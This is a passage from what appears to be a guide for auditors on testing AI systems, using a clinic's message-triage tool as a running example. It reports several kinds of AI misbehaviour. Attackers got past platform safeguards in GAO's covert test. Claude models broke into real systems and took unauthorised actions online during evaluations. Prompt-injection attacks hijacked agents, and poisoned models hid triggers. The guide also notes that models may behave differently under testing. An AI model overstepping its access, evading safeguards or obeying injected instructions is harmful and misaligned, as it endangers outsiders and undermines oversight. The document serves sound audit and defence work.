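Fourth, the team works out how each unsafe action could come about and lead to harm. In the case of the Friday message, the vendor designed the tool for a clinic with nurses on duty seven days a week, and the automatic reply promises a call within the hour. The manager later ended weekend shifts to save money and had no reason to think about the software. A patient with chest pain receives the reply and waits at home for the call instead of calling an ambulance. The classifier was right, the alarm sounded and the website sent its message. Because no component failed, FMEA would probably have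 missed this hazard.

STPA also produces requirements that an auditor can test. For example, the automatic reply must give the real opening hours and tell patients with certain symptoms to call an ambulance. The auditor can check this by sending a message on a Friday evening and reading the reply.

STPA takes more time than FMEA, and its results depend on whether the diagram shows how people really work. FMEA is better at finding faulty parts. Neither method estimates how often a hazard will arise. OMB doesn't prescribe a method, so an agency can comply with the memorandum without using either. An auditor short of time could run the third step of STPA on the two or three worst losses and check whether the agency's assessment covers the results.

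### Measuring harmful advice

Measuring how often a hazard arises requires direct tests. The best recent example is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often AI systems give medical advice that could harm patients. Its 100 cases, drawn from ten specialties, are based on real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the right advice, for a total of 1,100 items.

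For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Taking an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Ratings at either end of the scale mean that an error would cause severe harm, and the team called an error severe only if all three physicians did.

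In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug but wants to stay on it. A stronger answer, from GPT-5.5, was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. A weaker one, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was to give the next dose more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

The main analysis covered 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that checks only for dangerous recommendations would miss most of them. Every system also did worse on the variants, which suggests that irrelevant details in a patient's history can make the advice worse.

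Wu and colleagues compared these rates with doing nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better, but the baseline is easy to beat because a doctor without AI would still treat the patient. Doing nothing can cause harm only by omitting useful actions, so an omission could cause severe harm in roughly 37% of cases. In the remaining cases, only a bad recommendation could have done severe harm.

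The study also made a more realistic comparison in a randomised trial, in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to a GPT-5.4 chatbot, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but even with it they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions that the chatbot had made. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, they would have scored higher than both they and the chatbot did.

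The physicians in this trial seem to have relied too little on a capable chatbot, though an auditor might have expected them to rely on it too much. In either case, the model's error rate alone doesn't give the error rate of the people who use it, so the auditor should ask for a test that includes them.

Wu and colleagues say that these percentages are indicators for the selected cases, not estimates of clinical event rates. The cases are perplexing questions that doctors chose to send to specialists, and the scoring assumes that someone would follow the AI's answer to the letter. The scoring can also count an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

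*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) is a physician-led study in which four chatbots answered 222 patient questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now well out of date, but the clinic's patients are more like the people in this study than like the doctors in the other one. An auditor should prefer a study whose users resemble the system's own, and then check how much the model has changed since.

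Any large test of this kind needs automatic scoring, and the scorer can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues used AI models to compare each answer with the physicians' ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scorer agreed with physicians at 0.80, and physicians agreed with one another at 0.78. Without such a detailed guide, the results can be much worse. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different models acting as judges agreed on absolute scores at only about 0.04 on a similar scale. If a vendor reports that an AI judge found its product harmless, the auditor should ask how often that judge agrees with human experts on the same answers.

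### GAO's covert test

Medical tests like these measure harm to patients when people use AI in good faith. To test for misuse, someone has to pose as a malicious user. In spring 2026, GAO did so covertly with four of the most widely used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two attack scenarios and tested it once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the results were viable.

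All four platforms produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards triggered in every case, but the investigators got past them with commonly known techniques. A log that shows a safeguard triggering is therefore weak evidence that it prevented anything, so the auditor also has to find out what the user did next.

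GAO released the results in November without disclosing which platform produced each one, so buyers can't use them to choose a safer product. The companies told investigators that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, as ABC News also reported, and a buyer in December 2026 would be using different versions anyway. The information already existed, and GAO said the platforms' contribution was to assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. Here too the result depends on the baseline, which a comparison group doing the same task with only a search engine would measure more directly.

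The test gives agencies that use one of these platforms good reason not to rely on the vendor's safeguards alone. How much the result matters depends on what the agency uses the platform for. A public chatbot that answers any question is as exposed as the platforms themselves. The clinic's tool can only output "urgent" or "routine", so it could hardly help anyone plan an attack, even if it used the same model.

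### What a clean result shows

A single failure proves that a system can fail. A test without failures is harder to interpret, because the system may still fail at a rate too low for the test to reveal. Auditors can use simple probability to estimate how high that rate could be.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

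(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so unless *n* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If the clinic tests 300 messages and finds no errors, the system could still make 1,000 errors a year. The bound is the failure rate above which finding no errors would have been surprising. The actual rate could be lower, even zero. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

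In the covert test, one success in one attempt gives a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the success rate, so one platform's result doesn't show that a similar attempt would usually succeed. But four successes in four attempts make it unlikely that success is rare across the group.

The bound depends on several assumptions, and real tests often break them.

**The tests must be independent.** The 1,100 items in *First, do NOHARM* are 11 versions each of 100 cases, and a system that fails on one version of a case is likely to fail on others. Wu and colleagues report a correlation within cases of 0.5 to 0.85. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (11 − 1) × the correlation, which gives the equivalent of about 116 to 183 independent tests. If all 1,100 items were independent, a system with no failures would have an upper bound of 0.27% on its failure rate. The corrected bound is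 roughly 1.6% to 2.6%.

**The tests must represent actual use.** If the clinic's 300 messages are a fair sample of its ordinary messages, only one or two would describe an emergency, since emergencies are 0.5% of the total. Even if the sample had three emergencies and the system marked them all correctly, the upper bound on the rate of missed emergencies would be 63%. The clinic needs a separate test containing only emergencies, with at least 300 of them to rule out a miss rate above 1%.

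**The scorer must notice failures.** If the person or model scoring the test catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 tests with no recorded failures rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

An earlier test result may no longer apply if the model version, the prompt or the group of patients changes. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

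**The tester must report every run.** If the team fixed the tool after each failure and reran the same 300 messages until all of them passed, the final result mostly shows that the tool now handles those messages. An auditor should ask for the results of the earlier runs and for a test on new messages.

The calculation is of little use against an attacker, who looks for the inputs that fail instead of choosing them at random.

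### Tests that do harm themselves

A thorough test can itself create hazards, especially if testers give an AI agent tools and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one, a model got into a production database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*).

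Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search of the records had missed. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without the released products' cyber safeguards, as is normal for such evaluations, so isolation was the main protection for outsiders.

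Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to poor operational security and to the models' behaviour, including their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Correct configuration would have prevented the first four incidents, but the institute's test needed some other limit on what the model could do.

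TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one run in 23,500. If the runs had been independent, a pilot of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including an affected run. A test team therefore can't conclude from an incident-free pilot that its environment is safe, and has to check the isolation directly.

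Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reported that outside security experts also saw operational controls as the main lesson. Before accepting or commissioning a test of an AI agent, an auditor should ask for evidence of the following:

- **Isolation that someone has tried to break.** Before the first run and after every configuration change, an engineer should attempt to reach an outside address from within the environment. An instruction telling the model that it is offline is no substitute.
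- **Nothing real within reach.** The environment should contain invented records and no working passwords for live systems.
- **Written limits for any live access.** If the test needs the internet, the plan should list the permitted targets, the owners should have agreed, and the network should block everything else.
- **Someone able to stop the run.** Alerts on unexpected connections should reach a person who is on duty and has the authority to end the test.
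- **A complete list of runs and their logs.** Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and it eventually widened the search to roughly 481 million. Without a full list, nobody can show that a search for incidents covered everything.
- **A named owner for each duty.** When an outside firm builds the environment, the contract should state who checks the isolation and who notifies any victims.

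Simpler tools still need precautions, though simpler ones. If the clinic's auditor puts 40 mislabelled messages into the live queue, nurses may spend an hour on invented emergencies while a real patient waits. The practice queue should be separate from the live one, use copies of old messages with the names removed, and have no way to send replies to patients. Nurses should also do the exercise outside their shifts on the live queue, or have a colleague cover the live queue while they do it.

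## Has the system been tested for resilience?

The Trump administration's order calls for resilience against systematic vulnerabilities, adversarial manipulation and other malicious exploitation. Of these, only systematic vulnerabilities can cause a failure without an attacker. For example, if forty clinics rely on one vendor's model and the vendor's data centre floods, all forty lose the tool at once. The order introduces its list with "including", so the list isn't complete, and NIST's definition of resilience covers any unexpected adverse event or change.

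An agency that has done no resilience testing has not met the order's requirement to test regularly, but an auditor needs a further criterion to find that an agency's tests were too weak.

Four conditions need testing, each with its own measure. The examples are for the clinic tool that marks patients' messages as urgent or routine.

| Condition | Example at the clinic | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Someone writes a message designed to mislead the tool | Success rate, per attempt and per scenario |
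| Fault or outage | The vendor's server goes down | Loss of function, time to recover, messages lost |
| Changed conditions | The clinic takes over patients from another town | Fall in performance by group, site or period |
| Overload | An outbreak triples the number of messages | The volume at which urgent messages start to wait too long, and the time to clear the backlog |

Averaging these into one score makes little sense, because a model's resistance to attacks doesn't help patients when a power cut takes it offline.

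### Kinds of attack

NIST's vocabulary for attacks comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They classify attacks by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack takes place during training or after the model is in use. An auditor will mostly meet these classes:

- **Evasion.** The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Small changes to images have made vision models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.
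- **Poisoning.** The attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself. Some poisoned models behave normally until an input contains a particular pattern, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem.
- **Privacy attacks.** The attacker queries the model to learn about its training data or its design, for example whether a certain patient's messages were in the data.
- **Misuse.** The attacker gets round the restrictions on a model to obtain harmful output, as GAO's investigators did in their covert test.

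Systems built on language models are also vulnerable to **prompt injection**, in which someone hides hostile instructions in content the system reads, such as an email, file or web page. This works because the model receives its owner's instructions and that content as a single input, without a clear separation between them.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. In the clinic's tool, an injected instruction could at worst cause a wrong label. If the clinic replaced the tool with an agent that opens attached letters and forwards patients' records to outside specialists, the same weakness could lead it to send a patient's record to a stranger. The old test results would provide almost no evidence about the new system, even if the underlying model were the same.

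Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box tests are the most realistic simulation of an outsider's attack, but a white-box test is a better guide to the worst case, such as an attack by a vendor's former engineer.

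Unlike some cryptographic methods, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proofs of security. According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers therefore tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. Auditors have to rely on tests to judge how well a defence works, and the results depend heavily on who carries out the attacks.

### What happens when attackers adapt

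*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 experiment by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The experiment studied agent hijacking, in which prompt injection makes an agent take harmful actions. Staff used AgentDojo, a public test environment where an agent does simulated office work, travel booking, messaging and banking, and comes across data containing an attack. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting such attacks.

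The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the target's surroundings in detail.

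Both tests used the same model. An agency that stopped after the first would have reported a success rate about one-seventh of what a few determined people could achieve.

That model is long out of date. CAISI, its British counterpart and several AI developers have since worked with the security company Gray Swan on a larger test, run as a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

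Every model failed at least once. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). An auditor needs both the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios, because either one alone could mislead. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate as the attempts went on, with little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

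After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks against all the models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the sampled attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model tested with attacks collected against a weak one will therefore look safer than it is.

The competition gave attackers some advantages they would rarely have in practice. They could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks that develop over several exchanges.

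CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers do. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition were succeeding against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They had a group of cooperating AI agents attack seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attack.

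| Defending model | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and the strongest on Gemini 4 Argon. As a defender, Argon lost either none of the scenarios or a third of them, depending on how strong and patient the attacker was.

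These figures are for models, not finished products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google puts around its models, and the actions they tried to trigger were mostly harmless, so a model couldn't resist an attack by recognising the action as dangerous. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, attacks on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. An agency should test the system it runs, with its own safeguards switched on.

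A fixed list of known attacks is still worth running, because it takes little effort and a system that fails it has a serious problem. Passing it shows only that the system resists those attacks. It is little evidence that the system would resist someone who studies it and tries something else when an attack fails.

A longer list of attacks isn't necessarily better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a large set may contain the same attack many times. If a testing firm says it found 4,000 attacks, the auditor should ask how many different weaknesses they exploited.

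### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With a success rate of 2% and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
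|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

It makes no difference whether one person tries 50 times or 50 people try once each. For a public website, *k* might be in the thousands.

An agency can also use the formula in reverse to set a pass mark. Suppose the clinic will accept at most a 5% chance that someone extracts a patient's record within 50 attempts. The success rate per attempt then has to be about 0.1% or lower. By the 3/*n* bound, the clinic would need around 3,000 attempts without a success to support that figure, and the result would apply only to attackers like those in the test. Limiting how often anyone can try may be more practical.

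Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. CAISI tried attacks with five different malicious goals and found an average success rate of 57% on one attempt. Over 25 attempts, the formula would put the chance of success at almost 100%, but the actual average was 80%, probably because the success rates for the five goals were very different. For example, if one attack never succeeds and another succeeds 4% of the time, the average is 2%. Over 50 attempts, the first still never succeeds and the second has an 87% chance, so the average is 43.5%, well below the 64% in the table. Auditors should apply the formula to each scenario separately.

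The five goals also ranged in harm from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average across such goals can fall while the rate for the worst one rises, which is another reason to ask for each goal's results.

An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts. In the Google DeepMind test, Argon held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries. If each further try had been as likely to succeed as the earlier ones, Argon would have held out in about 74% after 320 tries, but it held out in 66%. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be chance, but we would expect a lower figure if the attackers were learning.

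### Changed conditions

A system can also fail, even without an attack or a fault, because its patients, users or surroundings differ from those its developer expected. An auditor can measure this by how much performance drops from one group, site or period to another.

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to US hospitals, has a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version after 2018. In 2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published an external validation, meaning a test that people other than the developer ran on their own patients. It was one of several that found the model was poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis.

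These studies use a measure called AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version, so in at least one setting it did worse than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools, not just the one for sepsis, generally did worse in outside studies than in the company's own, and that the results varied a lot.

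Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
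|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out because the model had no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row matters most to anyone installing the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37 on the 0-to-100 scale, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and no error message would have appeared. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on, but the differences remained. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large specialist hospitals, where more cases begin during the stay and patients tend to have more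 complicated illnesses.

The last row concerns patients the study left out. The model can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. Arguably, nobody needs a prediction for a patient who is already septic on arrival, but a hospital that expects an alert for those patients won't get one, so an auditor should always ask which cases a test left out.

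Once a model is live, its alerts can also distort measurements of its performance. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so the alert could help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis had not become more common since the switch, and pointed out that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. That makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

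The clinic can do a smaller version of this study. It would first decide how large a difference it will tolerate, then compare the share of emergencies the tool misses by site, month and patient's language. At a site with only ten emergencies a year, one miss changes the rate by ten percentage points, so the clinic would have to combine several years of data or write extra test messages for that site.

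### Faults and outages

Most organisations have a written plan for system failures, and a failover exercise tests whether staff can carry it out. ForHumanity, an organisation that writes criteria for independent audits of AI, defined resilience in 2021 as the speed and capability with which a system recovers from a major disruption. In its criteria, it suggests causing disruptions at random, measuring the recovery and checking that the continuity plan is accurate and up to date.

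At the clinic, the exercise would cut off the model and leave the nurses to read messages in order of arrival, as they did before the clinic bought the tool. It could go like this:

1. **Set the targets.** The clinic decides that nurses should be reading messages by hand within 30 minutes and that no message may go missing. A spare nurse reads everything that comes in during the exercise, so that no real emergency waits.
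2. **Cut the connection.** An engineer blocks access to the model on an ordinary working day without telling the nurses on shift.
3. **Record the times.** An observer notes when someone notices, when someone decides to switch, and when a nurse opens the first message under the manual process.
4. **Count the messages.** The observer compares the website's own log of messages received with the list of messages that nurses opened.
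5. **Reconnect the model.** The exercise ends when the backlog is gone and every message has one label and one owner, which may be hours after the server starts responding again.

Suppose the engineer cuts the connection at 10:00. Nobody notices until 10:40, because the urgent queue is also empty on a quiet morning. The first nurse starts reading by hand at 10:50, so the clinic has missed its 30-minute target. The clinic promises to answer urgent messages within an hour, which leaves only ten minutes to answer a patient who wrote at 10:00. By the end of the exercise, the website has logged 120 messages and the nurses have opened 117. The other three are in a folder that holds messages for the model, and the written procedure doesn't mention that folder.

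None of this would show up in a test of the model. The clinic can fix both problems cheaply, with an alarm for a lost connection and a line in the procedure about the folder.

An auditor should also ask how well the manual process works once it is running. Before the clinic had the tool, emergency messages waited too long three times as often, so an outage roughly triples the rate at best. It may raise the rate further, because nurses who haven't sorted messages for two years will be out of practice.

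Some faults are harder to notice than an outage. The model might stay connected, so that no connection alarm sounds, while the system labels every message "routine", perhaps because an update changed the format of the model's output and the software treats anything it can't read as routine. The clinic should simulate this fault on a separate copy of the system, where no patient can come to harm, and measure how long its monitoring takes to raise an alert.

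Recovery from poisoned data needs a separate exercise, which ForHumanity's criteria also call for, because switching to a backup doesn't help if the backup holds the same corrupted data. The team has to show that it can find a clean earlier version, restore it and identify which decisions the bad version affected.

GAO uses "fallback" to mean a predefined alternative, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, that keeps a critical cybersecurity function going when its AI fails. In November 2026, it listed fallbacks for such functions among the options policymakers could consider. This option isn't a requirement and doesn't cover clinics, but the definition is useful to any auditor because the alternative has to exist before the failure, so a plan to improvise one doesn't qualify.

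### Overload

In an overload test, the team raises the volume in steps until the service stops meeting its targets, then measures how long recovery takes. Staff also take part, which they did not do in the benefits office's load test.

Recovery can take much longer than the surge. Suppose the clinic normally receives 20 messages an hour and its nurses can handle 30. An outbreak of food poisoning raises the number to 60 for four hours. The backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 120. Once the volume is back to normal, the nurses can handle only ten more messages an hour than arrive, so they need another 12 hours to catch up. Adding one nurse who handles ten messages an hour would reduce the peak backlog to 80 and the recovery to four hours.

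The tool should help here because it puts urgent messages first, but an outbreak also changes what patients write. If the tool marks half of the 60 messages as urgent, the nurses will have no time for routine ones. If it marks more than half, urgent messages will pile up too. Sending three copies of an ordinary day's messages would not test for this, so the test messages should resemble those from a real outbreak.

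Attackers can also overload a system. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues includes energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a system's availability and require only the ability to send it queries. The clinic's figure for how many messages an hour the software can handle may be too high if the test used only ordinary messages.

### What the auditor asks for

The US Defense Department's questions for AI project teams are a useful example, although Order 13960 doesn't apply to the department. The department asks whether the team has tested all parts of the system, including sensors, data, model and surroundings, both separately and together. It also asks about robustness against natural and adversarial disturbances, attack, drift, poisoned data, human error and misuse.

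An auditor could use these questions to check the scope of a test, but they are less useful for judging its results. A team can answer most of them with "yes", and the testing questions include no pass mark and don't cover how long the system takes to recover from an outage. Instead of the yes-or-no question about attacks, an auditor could ask in how many of 100 scenarios an attacker who could only send messages succeeded within 150 tries, and how many such scenarios the agency had decided beforehand to accept.

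To answer a question like that, the auditor needs records of five things.

- **Scope.** The records should show which of the four conditions the team tested, on which parts of the system, and what it left out and why. A test of the vendor's model alone doesn't cover the agency's software or staff.
- **Version.** This includes the model, the instructions the agency gives it, the tools it can use and the safeguards that were on. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, so good results for the second version would have told them nothing about their own.
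- **The attacker's knowledge and budget.** "Our red team found nothing" could mean one person for an afternoon or ten specialists for a month. The auditor asks what the attackers knew, how many tries they had, which tools they used and whether they could change their approach after each failure.
- **The pass mark.** It should have a date earlier than the test and a reason that refers to the harm at stake. Otherwise, a team that sees a 3% success rate can decide afterwards that 5% was acceptable.
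- **Fixes and retests.** For each failure, the auditor looks for a decision to fix it or accept it, the name of whoever decided, and the result of a new test. Repeating the original attack shows only that the system now blocks that attack. The attackers should know about the fix and have a fresh budget to get round it.

Small agencies can't afford all of this testing for every system. For a tool that can do little harm, testing against a list of known attacks and running one failover exercise a year may be enough, provided that someone has recorded why. An agent that can send patients' records outside the clinic needs to be tested by people who adapt their attacks to its defences. If the agency can't afford that, it could instead remove the agent's ability to send records.

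## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

A safeguard is a technical or human measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as removing an AI agent's ability to send records. Most agencies can give an auditor a long list of safeguards. The auditor then has to find out which ones exist, what each could stop, and whether each worked throughout the audit period.

### Kinds of safeguard

| What it does | Common forms | Example at the clinic |
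|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | Access limits, filters on inputs and outputs, restricted permissions | The tool can label a message but can't delete it or answer it |
| Detects a problem | Monitoring, incident reports | A nurse reads through the routine queue at 4 p.m. every working day |
| Limits or corrects harm | Fail-safe, return to an earlier version (rollback), shutdown, human review, appeal | A manager can switch the tool off, and nurses then read messages in order of arrival |

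A safeguard that only detects problems needs another that acts on them. For example, a monitoring alarm does little to protect patients if nobody on duty has permission to switch the tool off.

A policy alone is not a safeguard: if the clinic's handbook says that nurses check the routine queue daily, patients are protected only if a nurse does it. The auditor can use the handbook as a criterion for checking the nurses' actual work. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example of turning a policy into a requirement that can be tested. If a usage policy says that users may not use a model for malicious cyber attacks, the developer should require its safeguards to prevent users from doing so.

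### Matching safeguards to hazards

The auditor first lists the safeguards, using the impact assessment, the vendor's contract, the live settings and interviews with staff. The interviews often reveal safeguards that nobody wrote down. For example, one of the clinic's nurses might always look first at messages from patients over 80, which is useful but stops when that nurse is on holiday.

The next job is to link each safeguard to a hazard from the hazard analysis.

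| Hazard at the clinic | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An emergency message sits in the routine queue | A rule that moves any message containing "chest pain" to the urgent queue; the 4 p.m. read-through |
| An emergency message arrives when no nurse is on duty | An automatic reply that gives the opening hours and tells patients with certain symptoms to call an ambulance |
| The vendor's server goes down | An alarm for a lost connection; reading by hand |
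| An update makes the system label every message "routine" | None |

The empty row is a gap that the auditor would have missed by checking only the clinic's own list of safeguards. A safeguard can also exist but cover only part of what it should. In October 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then extended that coverage. Sometimes a required control is absent, as when auditors found authorizations to operate missing at the US Department of Agriculture.

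Some safeguards address no hazard on the list. For example, the vendor may have included a filter that rejects messages with swear words. It has no clear purpose at a clinic, and a patient who swears because of severe pain might get no answer, so the filter itself belongs on the list of hazards.

### Could the safeguard work?

**Design effectiveness** means that a safeguard would meet its purpose if it worked as described. The auditor can often judge this without looking at logs.

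The 4 p.m. read-through is well designed for an infected wound, because it cuts the longest wait from three working days to about one. But a patient who writes about a heart attack at 9 a.m. waits seven hours even if the nurse never skips a day, so the design is poor for that hazard. This is why the auditor links safeguards to hazards first.

The "chest pain" rule acts at once, but only on those words, so it misses a patient who writes that "an elephant is sitting on my chest". The clinic could add more phrases, but that would cause more false alarms. Of the clinic's 100,000 messages a year, 99,500 are not emergencies. If a longer list of phrases wrongly moved 2% of those to the urgent queue, nurses would get 1,990 false alarms a year, or about eight per working day. They could probably cope with that, but at 20% they would get about 80 a day and might stop treating the queue as urgent.

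Safeguard tests should report false alarms as well as misses. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends this for the filters that keep AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Developers would report how often these filters wrongly block harmless requests, since a filter that blocks all biology questions would otherwise get a perfect score.

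### Did it work all year?

**Operating effectiveness** means that the safeguard worked as described throughout the period audited. Auditors can test this by inspecting settings, sampling logs and rerunning the control themselves. Each method can reveal failures that the others miss.

The auditor inspects settings on the live system, because the design document may describe a version that was never installed. The auditor checks whether the "chest pain" rule is on, who can turn it off, and when it was last changed. The rule may be on today but have been off earlier, so the auditor also reads the change log for the whole period. The log might show that an engineer turned the rule off for an update in March and forgot to turn it back on for three weeks.

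For the read-through, the nurse signs a log each day. The auditor picks 25 of the year's 250 working days at random and finds a signature on all of them. By the calculation behind the 3/*n* bound, the 95% upper limit on the share of days without a signature is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%.

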